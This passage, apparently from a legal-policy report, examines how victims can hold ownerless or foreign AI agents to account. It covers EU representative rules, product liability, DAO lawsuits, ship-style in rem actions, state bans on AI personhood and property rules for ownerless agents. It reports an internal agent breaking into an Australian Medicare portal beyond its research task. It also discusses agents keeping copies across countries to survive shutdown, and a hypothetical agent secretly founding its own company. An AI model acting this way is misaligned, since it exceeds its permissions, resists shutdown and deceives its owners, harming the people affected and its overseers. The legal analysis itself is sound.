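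The EU AI Act requires a foreign company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to appoint an authorised representative there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the authorities' questions and cooperates with them. Under the open-source exception, a company doesn't need a representative if it publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Many of the models that a hobbyist could download and turn into an agent fall below that threshold, so the models that are hardest to trace may have no representative.

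Foreign providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will need a representative too, but not before December 2027. An agent that writes code or sells T-shirts would not normally count as high-risk.

Another weakness of the duty is that a representative who has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why. The resignation gives the authorities a useful warning but leaves them without a local contact when they most need one. The Act also doesn't make the representative a substitute defendant or require it to compensate the company's victims. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), an English judge similarly held that GDPR representatives cannot be sued for the foreign company's breaches.

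The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, goes further because it gives victims somebody local to sue.

| Who is liable for a defective product | When |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Always, wherever it is |
| The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| A fulfilment company that stores, packs or dispatches the product | There is also no importer or representative in the EU |
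| A distributor, such as a shop | The victim cannot identify anyone above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name someone within a month of being asked |
| An online marketplace | As for a distributor, if the marketplace looked to an average consumer like the seller |

Suppose a company in Texas makes a home-management agent, and a German electronics chain imports it on a small plug-in box. The agent turns off a family's heating in January, the pipes burst, and the repairs cost €30,000. The family can sue the chain in Germany without having to pursue the Texas company. If the agent ran on a defective model from another company, that company may be liable as well. The chain will try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and it has much more leverage than the family because it can put a right to reimbursement in its contract or stop buying the product.

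Suppose the family downloaded the agent directly from the Texan company's website. Nobody imported it, stored it in a warehouse or sold it in a shop, so the family can sue only the manufacturer, unless the manufacturer has appointed a representative. A representative appointed under the AI Act might also count as one under the Directive, which defines the role broadly. If so, the two laws together would let the family sue someone appointed as a contact person. Representatives would presumably then charge more, or refuse to act for developers who seemed likely to cause trouble.

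The Directive also leaves out much of the harm that agents do. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and lost or corrupted personal data files. The two defrauded teachers could not use it to recover their savings, nor could a company use it to claim for a warehouse full of spoiled food. An agent that someone runs from a server abroad and never supplies to anybody in Europe may not be on the European market, which would put it outside the Directive. Where nobody is liable, the Directive merely permits governments to set up compensation schemes.

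### Suing Ooki DAO through a chat box

Ooki DAO had no office, directors or representative. It ran a service, taken over from the company bZeroX, for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, considered the service illegal and sued the DAO in California in September 2022.

A lawsuit normally cannot begin until the plaintiff delivers the papers to the defendant. The regulator posted them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and announced them in its online forum, and on 3 October Judge William Orrick accepted this as proper delivery. Baker McKenzie (2022), a law firm, explains that he treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group like a club, and relied on a California statute that lets a judge decide how to notify an association that has named nobody to receive legal papers. Four outside groups asked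 him to reconsider.

It then emerged that the regulator knew two of the DAO's members were Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, the founders of bZeroX, who lived in the United States. The judge told the regulator to serve them in person as well, according to the National Law Review.

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who said that anyone defending it would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. In June 2023 the judge ruled for the regulator by default. He held that a DAO is a "person" under the relevant statute and ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542, according to the CFTC (2023).

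The judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) also shows the limits of the court's power. It orders anyone who provides web hosting or domain names to the DAO in the United States, and who learns of the order, to take down the offending pages. A host in another country had no duty to obey. The order applied to web pages and did not require anyone to remove the trading software from the blockchain.

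The regulator's case was easier to win because two identifiable Americans, Bean and Kistner, helped tie the DAO to the United States. They settled with the regulator for $250,000, CoinGeek reports. If every member had lived in countries that ignored American judgments, the regulator could still have posted its papers in the chat box and won by default. It could then have turned to the web hosts and domain companies, but it would have had no one to collect the fine from.

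An ownerless agent would be an even stranger defendant than a club. A notice on a club's forum might reach a member who can respond. An agent might read the court papers and even reply, but it would have no owner or members to notify.

### When a state shields the creator

Some creators live in countries that will not extradite them. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, for example, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

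This protection lasts only as long as the person stays at home. Roman Seleznev, a Russian hacker who stole card details from American businesses, went on holiday to the Maldives in 2014. The authorities there handed him to American agents, and a court in Seattle later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Russia got him back in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Executives of a company like Clearview have business reasons to travel, but someone living off an agent's earnings could stay at home for years.

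A creator who works for a foreign government has better protection, because a country's courts generally cannot hear suits against another country's government unless an exception applies. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an American citizen living in Maryland accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware that recorded his calls. American law makes an exception for wrongs committed in the United States, but a federal appeals court held that the entire wrong must occur there. It dismissed the case because Ethiopia had planned the operation and sent the spyware from abroad. Under that reasoning, a foreign intelligence agency could run an AI agent from its own country and be immune from such a claim, whatever the agent did on American computers.

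Courts have been less generous to private companies that work for governments. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to states, argued that it shared its customers' immunity when WhatsApp sued it in California. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge later cut the punitive damages to around $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

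Clearview has tried a subtler version in the British case. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, it argues that British data law does not cover its work for foreign police and security agencies, but it does not claim immunity for its own activities. Rijo's only source for this argument is Privacy International, a charity that opposes Clearview. If the argument succeeded, a developer could put part of an agent's work beyond a foreign regulator's reach by selling it to a government.

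The hackers behind PlugX, the abandoned worm, worked for a government client, and their home country had no extradition treaty with the United States. American officials could therefore do little except clean the infected machines.

### Shell companies and scattered servers

Even without a friendly government, a creator can stay out of reach if a court can reach only an empty company. The victim then knows which company owns the agent and may even win a judgment against that company, but it has no money and its records do not show who has the money. Even a well-known business can be hard to trace. PimEyes, another face-search service, appears to be registered in Belize, according to Solomon. Solomon's Italian partner also found smaller face-search services that operate anonymously, charge in cryptocurrency and use offshore servers.

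A company can hide its owner in the United States as well as in Belize. Delaware and Wyoming do not publish the owners of the companies they register, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to the federal government. An English court can order a firm that innocently helped a wrongdoer, such as by setting up the company, to name its client. The order is of little use if the firm is abroad or if the client was another shell company.

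An agent's servers may also be spread across several countries, and each country's authorities can act only on their own territory. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can therefore make self-sustaining agents rarer but cannot rule them out. Suppose an agent has copies in five countries, and each country has an independent 80% chance of shutting down its copy. The chance that all five are shut down is only 33%, and a surviving copy might start replacements. Even at 95% per country, the agent has almost a one-in-four chance of surviving.

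Those figures are based on the assumption that the countries are independent, so they may overstate how safe the agent is. One American cloud company may own servers in Dublin, Singapore and São Paulo, and a court with power over the company can give it orders about all three. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American investigators can demand data that an American provider stores abroad. An agent trying to avoid the courts would gain more protection by renting from companies based in different countries than by renting machines located in different countries.

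Police forces can also coordinate. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over several hundred servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. The operation took about two years to prepare, and Emotet was back by November.

### The Medicare portal breach

The breach of an Australian Medicare website in June 2026 is an unusually favourable case for the victim, a government agency with its own cybersecurity staff. Few foreign defendants are easier to find than OpenAI, and Australia is a close ally of the United States.

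Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files.

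OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

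The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, then knew about it for at least 29 days before Australia did. A law giving Australian courts more power over foreign companies would not have shortened the first period, but it might have shortened the second if it had required companies to report such incidents quickly.

Once Australia learned of the breach, it used diplomacy. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). The article also reports that three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

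Albanese could expect Altman to take the call because OpenAI sells its products in Australia and wants to keep doing so. That gave the government leverage before any court was involved. The government would have had no such leverage over an operator with no Australian customers, and it might never have learned of the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* notes that no settled rule holds a laboratory responsible for its escaped agents, so it is as uncertain here as in the Hugging Face case whether OpenAI owes anybody money.

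### Treaties or pressure at home

Borders can matter much less between countries that trust one another's courts. Within the EU, a civil judgment from one member state is enforceable in the others without a separate procedure to approve it. If the teacher in Leeds had lived in Lyon, she could have had a French judgment enforced in Poland with little trouble.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention offers a weaker version to the rest of the world. It took effect in 2023 and binds the EU and the United Kingdom, among others. The United States signed it in 2022, but a signature alone does not bind American courts. Negotiations on a worldwide agreement began in 1992.

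The Convention would help few victims of AI agents. It does not cover fines, so it could not have helped the Greek regulator, and it excludes defamation and privacy. For other wrongs, its main rule covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and requires that the act directly causing the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The Leeds teacher lost money, so that rule would not help her. If the agent had wrecked her boiler, the man in Warsaw could argue that the relevant act was his own, in Poland, and she could argue that it was the agent's, in Leeds. A court would have to decide between them, because the drafters were not thinking about software that acts for itself.

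Agreements on criminal matters are more developed. The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime commits its members, about 80 countries, to preserve electronic evidence for one another and help collect it. Investigators could then get a host's records before the host deletes them. Russia and China have not joined.

Governments can put pressure on companies within their own borders without waiting for a treaty. Canada did this in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). A small technology company had won court orders against a distributor that was selling copies of its products, but the distributor left British Columbia and kept selling from an unknown location. The courts ordered Google, which had done nothing wrong, to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order. Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement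 of the order in the United States.

Such pressure is quick because only one country has to agree to it. It is also well suited to agents, which depend on hosts, payment companies and model providers that often have staff and property in the countries where the harm occurs. Its main limitation is that it rarely provides compensation. Removing the distributor from Google's search results could hurt its business, but could not compensate Equustek for its losses. Such orders also burden companies that did not cause the problem, and those companies may respond by refusing customers who merely look risky.

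A more basic objection to making every judgment enforceable everywhere is that some judgments are bad. A government might obtain one against an exile whose agent publishes evidence of corruption. For this kind of reason, the SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. The statute protects journalists from hostile foreign courts, but it would also protect an American whose agent defamed somebody in London, unless the victim could meet the American standard.

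Over the next few years, pressure on local companies is likely to do more than treaties to stop an agent. A victim seeking compensation usually needs a court where the creator or the creator's money is. Treaties are the better long-term approach to that problem, though they would do nothing about a creator in a country that refuses to sign.

### Would states compete to be havens?

Small states have for decades collected fees for registering foreign-owned companies and ships, while most victims of any wrongdoing live elsewhere. A government could see a similar opportunity in offering AI developers secret ownership and a promise to ignore foreign judgments. The Cook Islands already offers trusts with similar protections, as American regulators found when they tried to recover the telemarketers' money.

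Hosting agents beyond the court's reach would be harder. In 2000 a company called HavenCo set up servers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the English coast whose owners claim it is an independent country, and promised customers freedom from other countries' laws. It attracted few customers and went offline in 2008. It depended for its internet connection on companies on land, which answered to ordinary governments.

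Agents need far more computing power than HavenCo had, and a small state that hosted them would have to import the chips and keep its access to foreign banks. Other governments can make both difficult. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Few governments would accept a loss that large in exchange for registration fees from AI developers.

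However, a developer could register a company in a haven and run the agent on rented computers in Frankfurt, which would hide the owner but leave the agent within reach of German courts. Havens therefore seem more likely to compete on secrecy than on computing, and secrecy would do more to prevent victims from being paid than to prevent authorities from shutting agents down.

Large countries may be the more important havens, at least for their own companies. They have the chips and the banks, and they are hard to pressure financially. Solomon reports that Clearview has American government contracts and that the Trump administration has treated European penalties on American technology companies as unfair. The United States could protect Clearview from €95.7 million in fines by leaving them uncollected, without changing its laws.

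## Can the law proceed against the agent itself?

When a victim cannot sue any person, there may still be assets to seize, such as the money in the agent's wallet. An in rem action is a lawsuit against a thing, most often a ship, which the court can sell to pay the claim even if its owner never appears. Leibo and colleagues want courts to treat ownerless agents in much the same way.

### How a court arrests a ship

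Suppose a freighter rams a pier in Savannah and does $2 million of damage. The freighter's owner is a shell company in a country whose courts don't enforce American judgments. The pier's owner can sue the freighter itself, by name, in five steps.

1. The pier's owner files a complaint in federal court. Under OpenJurist's *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions*, a judge reviews it and, if the conditions for an in rem action appear to exist, has the clerk issue a warrant for the ship's arrest. In an emergency the clerk can issue the warrant without a judge, and the pier's owner has to justify the hurry afterwards.
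2. A US marshal serves the warrant on board and takes custody of the ship.
3. The shipowner can free the ship by posting security, usually a guarantee from its insurer. If the ship is still under arrest after 14 days, the pier's owner must announce the case in a newspaper, according to the UK P&I Club's *Arrest of Ships in USA*.
4. Anyone who claims to own the ship can file a statement of interest and defend the case. Other creditors can add their own claims.
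5. If nobody defends the ship, the court gives judgment by default and the marshal auctions it. The costs of keeping the ship come out of the price first, and then the creditors get their shares in order of rank. The buyer takes the ship free of the old claims.

*Maritime Attachment and Vessel Arrest in the US*, a guide by the law firm Seward & Kissel, explains that these powers are strong because ships are "moving targets".

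A ship can be liable even when its owner is not. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision with another vessel caused by a careless pilot, even though New York law had required the ship to take the pilot on. This rule is attractive for harm by AI agents because if an owner took every reasonable precaution before dying, their estate owes nothing.

Most arrested ships are never auctioned, because the owner wants the ship back and the insurer puts up a guarantee. In 1997, the House of Lords even held in the *Indian Grace* case that an in rem action is a claim against the ship's owners. American courts still treat the ship itself as the defendant. The American view suits ownerless agents better, but arrest loses its usual leverage if nobody wants the agent back.

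### The case for treating agents like ships

Leibo and colleagues first consider a simpler solution, which is to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. The sponsor could be an owner, who may sell or destroy the agent, or a guardian, who manages its affairs much as a board of directors manages a company's. They think both would fail. A sponsor might escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. A sponsor can also die or hide, leaving the victim with no one to hold liable.

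The first reason is weak because a legislature that can require a sponsor can also make the sponsor strictly liable, and California has already banned part of this defence. The second reason is better, but it shows only that a sponsor rule will sometimes fail, so it supports an action against the agent as a fallback for those cases, not as a replacement for sponsors.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's money, its software and, if the law required agents to register before they could trade, its registration. Seizing the software would work only if the authorities found every copy. Model companies and other businesses would refuse to deal with an agent that had lost its registration, but only if they checked its status.

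Courts have more experience seizing digital money. In 2020 the US government brought an in rem case against about 69,370 bitcoins from Silk Road, an online drug market. In 2019 an English insurer that had paid a ransom in bitcoin obtained an order freezing about 96 of the coins, although it could name the hackers only as "persons unknown". Neither court had to treat the bitcoin or any software as a person.

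In both cases, somebody could hand over the coins. The hacker who held the Silk Road bitcoins agreed to give them up, and the insurer had traced its coins to an exchange, Bitfinex. American procedure for seizing intangible property depends on there being such a person. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York's *2023 Admiralty Rules* (2023), the court orders whoever controls the property to explain within 14 days why they should not deliver it. Nobody can obey that order if the only key to a wallet is inside a secure enclave.

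Most victims of agents would also need a new law to proceed against the agent itself. A collision gives the victim a maritime lien, a right in the ship that survives its sale. If an agent defrauds someone on land, the victim has no such right in the agent or in money that cannot be traced to the fraud.

A 1999 act of Congress lets a trademark owner who cannot find the person behind an infringing web address bring an in rem action against the address itself, in the district where the company that registers it is located. The court can cancel the address or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it cannot award damages. A similar law for agents would probably be better at stopping them than at compensating their victims.

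### A Roman model for required capital

An agent that owns nothing is not worth suing, so Leibo and colleagues would consider requiring agents to have capital or insurance. Their model is Roman law, under which an enslaved person could not own property but could, with the owner's permission, trade using a separate fund called the peculium. People who did business with the enslaved person could sue the owner, whose liability was generally limited to the value of the fund. The modern equivalent would be money held in escrow for each agent.

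Leibo and colleagues propose this for agents that have an owner, but it could also help after the owner disappears, because the bank would still hold the money and the agent could not move it.

The Roman rules also had two features that Leibo and colleagues do not discuss. First, an owner who had profited from a deal owed that profit to the creditor on top of the fund. Second, the fund mainly covered contracts. If an enslaved person stole or damaged something, the owner had to pay for the loss in full or surrender that person to the victim. Surrendering an AI agent would do little for the person it harmed, so a modern fund would need to cover accidents and fraud as well as contracts.

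### A $5,000 agent and a $500,000 loss

Suppose an ownerless agent has $5,000 in its wallet and wrecks a company's customer database, which costs $500,000 to rebuild. Even if a court seized all the money in the wallet, the company would recover only 1% of its loss. Legal fees could use up the same amount before anyone found the wallet, so the company would have no financial reason to sue.

Some agents hold more money. The surviving Spore.fun agent had about $114,000, which would have covered 23% of the loss. A ship's value can also be less than the claims against it. After the *Titanic* sank, its owners asked an American court to limit their liability to about $92,000, mostly the value of the lifeboats and of fares already paid, against claims of more than $16 million. They settled for $664,000, or about 4% of the claims.

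At a running cost of $1 to $5.60 an hour, the $5,000 would keep the agent going for between five weeks and seven months. Taking the money could therefore stop an agent with no other income, even though it would barely compensate the victim. That makes the action more useful to a public authority trying to prevent further harm than to a private company trying to recover its losses.

Requiring the agent to hold capital would improve the company's position, but a fund large enough to cover the whole loss would tie up $500,000, which would cost $25,000 a year at 5% interest. Few of the agents that companies have tested in business could have afforded that. A $50,000 fund would cost $2,500 a year and cover a tenth of this loss, though it would fully cover many smaller ones.

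An agent might also move its money before a court can seize it. A ship needs hours to leave port, and the marshal can see it. A crypto transfer usually takes minutes, and an agent that reads its email might learn about the case in time to make one. Under the federal rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the court can order whoever has the missing property to explain why they should not hand it over, but this again helps only if the money has reached an exchange or an identifiable person. According to Justia's *Rule E*, maritime in rem papers must also be served within limited territory, which is hard to apply to a wallet because, unlike a ship in port, it has no obvious location.

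An even bigger difference is that an agent can have copies. Arresting a ship keeps it from doing more damage, but seizing one copy of an agent does nothing to the others. English law sometimes lets a claimant arrest another ship that belongs to the same owner. A legislature could similarly let claimants recover from every copy's wallet for harm done by any copy. If the agent had ten copies with $5,000 each, the company could then recover up to $50,000. But copies with no owner can't be linked by shared ownership, so the law would have to link them through their code or their payments. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording each agent's creator permanently on a blockchain. That would help with copies made openly, but an agent trying to hide its copies would not record them.

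A legal action against a large wallet might at least lead an owner to come forward, because somebody who secretly controlled $114,000 would have to identify themselves or lose it. Most people would stay hidden if the wallet held only $5,000.

### Would an agent with property have something to lose?

The threat of seizure might also prevent harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue for giving AIs private-law rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. In Leibo and colleagues' summary of the argument, an AI without property has nothing to lose, but sanctions can deter an AI that owns property, as they deter people and corporations.

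Suppose our agent could make $2,000 from a fraud, but there is a 50% chance that a court would then seize its $5,000. The expected loss is $2,500, so an agent that wanted as much money as possible would not commit the fraud. If it could first move $4,900 to a new wallet under a new name, the expected loss would fall to $50 and the fraud would be profitable.

Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem. An agent can clone itself and get new credentials, whereas people cannot easily change their faces or replace everyone who knows them. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which the owners of a failed firm set up to carry on its business without its debts.

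A threat can still deter an agent that would lose something it cannot take with it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can change their names freely, a community can protect itself by distrusting newcomers until they prove themselves. If our agent would lose $4,000 of business while it rebuilt its reputation under a new name, its expected loss from the fraud would rise to $2,050, and the fraud would no longer be profitable. A deposit in escrow has the same effect because the agent cannot move it in minutes, as it can some other property.

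Distrust of new agents also burdens the honest ones. As one would expect from Shavell's work on people who cannot pay, the threat of losing property deters an agent only up to the property's value.

Salib and Goldstein are also writing about much more capable systems, which have their own goals and can plan around the law. They want to give such systems a reason to cooperate with humans instead of fighting them. An abandoned agent that slowly drifts into sending false invoices may not consider the risk of a lawsuit at all. In that case, the threat of losing its money would not change its behaviour, though a court could still make it less harmful by taking the money.

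### A shield for the people who profit

Suppose the developer of the agent with $5,000 in its wallet still owns it and has been collecting $3,000 a month from its earnings. If the law held the agent responsible in the developer's place, the company with the wrecked database could take the $5,000, but the developer would keep the money already collected. A developer could plan for this by leaving as little as possible in the agent's wallet.

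Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned about this kind of abuse in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments created to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the House of Lords held that creditors could not recover the debts from its member states. The paper concludes that the difficulty of holding AI persons to account outweighs any moral interest that their legal personality might protect.

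In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI.

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that holding an AI responsible need not relieve anyone else of responsibility. Courts already hold several people liable for one injury. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding guidelines, the victim can then claim the full amount from any of them. If the agent and its developer were both liable in this way, the company could collect $5,000 from the agent and the other $495,000 from the developer. Waltermann argues that the law could work this way but leaves open whether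 it should.

Qu and colleagues propose a version of this for self-sustaining agents, in which courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds. People who "materially enable or benefit from deployment" would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. The Roman rule about an owner's profits similarly tied liability to benefit.

This meets the objection as long as legislators both make the agent a legal person and hold its backers liable. They might create the legal person first and postpone the backers' liability, or the industry might persuade them to weaken that liability. The proposal also doesn't help against a developer whom nobody can identify, but anonymity already protects that developer, so an action against the agent would not leave the victim worse off.

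Giving an agent legal personality could make it easier to recover money from the people behind it. Most American states let creditors undo certain payments that an insolvent debtor made without getting fair value in return, often for up to four years, but the debtor has to be a legal person. If the agent were one, and had made such payments of $3,000 a month to its developer while insolvent, a company it owed money might recover a year's payments, or $36,000. Otherwise, the company would need some other claim against the developer.

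Still, much of what Leibo and colleagues want is possible without making the agent a person. A court can seize a ship or a bitcoin without deciding that the ship or bitcoin can own property or make contracts. A law that only let courts pay victims from an agent's assets would provide most of the benefit and do much less to shield people from liability, since nobody could use the agent as a substitute defendant.

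### Companies with no members

Software might also acquire legal standing through ordinary company law. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how someone could arrange this with an American limited liability company. The founder sets up a company with one member and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers the program and some money to the company, and resigns. The company can own property, make contracts and sue, and no human controls it.

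The last step is difficult because, in many states, a limited liability company must dissolve if it has no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the founder might be able to write the agreement to avoid this, but others, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, have rejected his reading of the statutes. A DAO faces a more direct obstacle in Wyoming, where it must dissolve when no natural person controls it.

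If Bayern's method worked, it could make an agent easier to sue. A registered company has a name and somebody who accepts court papers for it, and a court can seize its assets without any new theory of legal personality. But the company might have only $5,000 to seize, like the agent in the example.

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, was more alarmed. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller is an advantage. The program could use the company's identity to hide that it was software. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration if one state becomes strict, so states that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict.

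LoPucki is right that secrecy makes these companies hard to detect, but it hides human criminals just as well, and they can benefit from it without resigning from their companies. His argument supports requiring companies to reveal their owners at least as strongly as it supports worrying about companies that have none.

### American states that rule out AI personality

No court or legislature has clearly recognised an AI as a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers this a likely publicity stunt. At least nine American states have introduced or passed bills to deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

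In 2022 Idaho became the first state to deny legal personhood to AI. Its statute also covers nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and is in the part of the state code about who can be a party to a lawsuit. In 2024 Utah barred its courts, agencies and legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. Utah defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of humans, so the law appears to rule out even a limited personhood that would only let victims sue the AI. An animal rights group challenged Utah's law, but a trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

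Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, software or any type of machine. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person", though the state often appears on lists of states with bans. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

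Ownerless agents had little to do with these bills. Idaho's sponsor said the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared legal rights for farm animals, and Utah's complained about environmentalists using personhood as a weapon. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that people had tried to enter as candidates for office. Oklahoma's sponsor came closest to the objection about shields, since The Regulatory Review reports that he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

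Under these laws, a company could not persuade a state court in Idaho or Utah that its agent was a separate person and should pay instead. But a victim who has nobody else to sue cannot name the agent as a defendant either. The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing them as the science of AI consciousness develops. These omissions matter less for ownerless agents, because a later legislature could create a special action against them without settling whether they are conscious.

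The bans probably leave room for an action against an agent's money, since state courts regularly hear forfeiture cases against cars and cash without treating them as persons. The bans also leave company law largely alone. Idaho's statute preserves personhood for corporations that already had it, although Linda Halsey has argued, as Liebman notes, that the ban conflicts with the legal personality of companies that AI runs. In Utah, a DAO that meets the state's requirements is a legal entity that can sue and be sued, under Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 48-5-104* (2026). If an agent made all of a DAO's decisions, a victim might be able to sue the DAO without asking the court to recognise the agent.

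The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further than any of these laws. The bill would bar an AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. Its assets would count as those of the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and that person or a user would answer for the harm it caused. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026.

The Ohio rule could help when an agent's owner has died, because it would confirm that the wallet belongs to somebody whose estate a victim can sue. It would help less when nobody knows who the responsible person is. The money would then belong to an unknown person, and under the bill "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void". A court might read those words as blocking an action against the wallet, although the sponsors say they are concerned with people who avoid responsibility. Legislators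 could keep the ban and remove the doubt by allowing a court to pay an agent's victims from its assets if nobody claims those assets within a fixed time after public notice.

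## Could an ownerless agent be given a new owner?

Seizing an agent's money still leaves the agent without an owner. Property law has old rules for things that nobody owns, such as wild deer. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes applying these rules to AI. He wants every agent to end up with somebody who can pay its taxes and answer for the harm it does.

### Giving up an agent to avoid tax

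Fagan, a law professor, starts with a tax problem. He imagines an automated newsletter that collects news stories, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep earning money, but the tax authorities would have nobody to bill.

An untaxed business can also undercut its competitors. Suppose two identical tax preparation services each make $100,000 in profit. The one with a corporate owner pays $21,000 in US federal tax, while the ownerless one can use that money to lower its prices. Customers who don't care which they use would gradually move to the ownerless service.

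The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar problem in a 2023 Bloomberg column. Agents can create other agents without instructions from a person, and Cowen suggested that nobody would own the new ones. He also asked, as Fagan quotes him, why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes when they could program it, "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free".

Under current American law, renouncing ownership of an agent would probably not be enough to avoid tax on its income. In *Helvering v. Clifford* (1940), the Supreme Court taxed a man on the income of a trust he had set up for his wife, because he kept so much control that he was still in substance the owner. Someone who renounced an agent but went on directing it would be in a similar position if the authorities could find them, so the scheme depends on secrecy. American businesses must also withhold 24% of many payments to contractors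 who don't supply a taxpayer number, and this would apply to some of an ownerless agent's income.

So far the problem is hypothetical. An agent owes income tax only if it makes a profit, and all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest test lost money.

### When someone can trace the agent

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent, Inc. owns an agent called Orphan AI. The agent looks for gaps between existing patents and suggests inventions to fill them. Parent tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the agent keeps some of its discoveries, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on those discoveries. Software can't legally run its own company today, so Fagan asks what should happen if the law changed.

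He would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent under the doctrine of accession, which awards a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest to the owner of the money that earned it.

The comparison with a calf fits an agent awkwardly, because a calf needs its mother while an agent can work far from its creator. Fagan finds a closer match in the rule for mixed goods. When two people's contributions combine into one product, whoever made the more valuable contribution owns it. Orphan AI did most of the work, but it would not have existed without Parent. Fagan acknowledges that a court could choose a different test. David Hume thought an object's separateness might matter, which would favour Orphan AI.

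Fagan answers the question by looking at incentives. Parent would invest less in building the agent if it could not keep what the agent produced, and he thinks even splitting the proceeds would discourage investment.

Parent could also be strictly liable for what the agent and its offspring do, which matters more to victims. If Cowen were right that nobody owns an agent's offspring, an owner could avoid responsibility by waiting for one agent to create another.

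### When nobody can trace it

An agent might be untraceable because its owner lost track of it, because another agent created it, or because somebody designed it that way. Fagan's solution depends on where the agent runs.

If an ownerless agent runs on a private server, he would normally give it to the server's owner, again by accession. Suppose an employee builds an AI on a start-up's server and leaves, and the AI later creates an agent that nobody there recognises. If outsiders can't reach the server, the agent almost certainly came from inside the start-up, so the start-up is a sensible owner.

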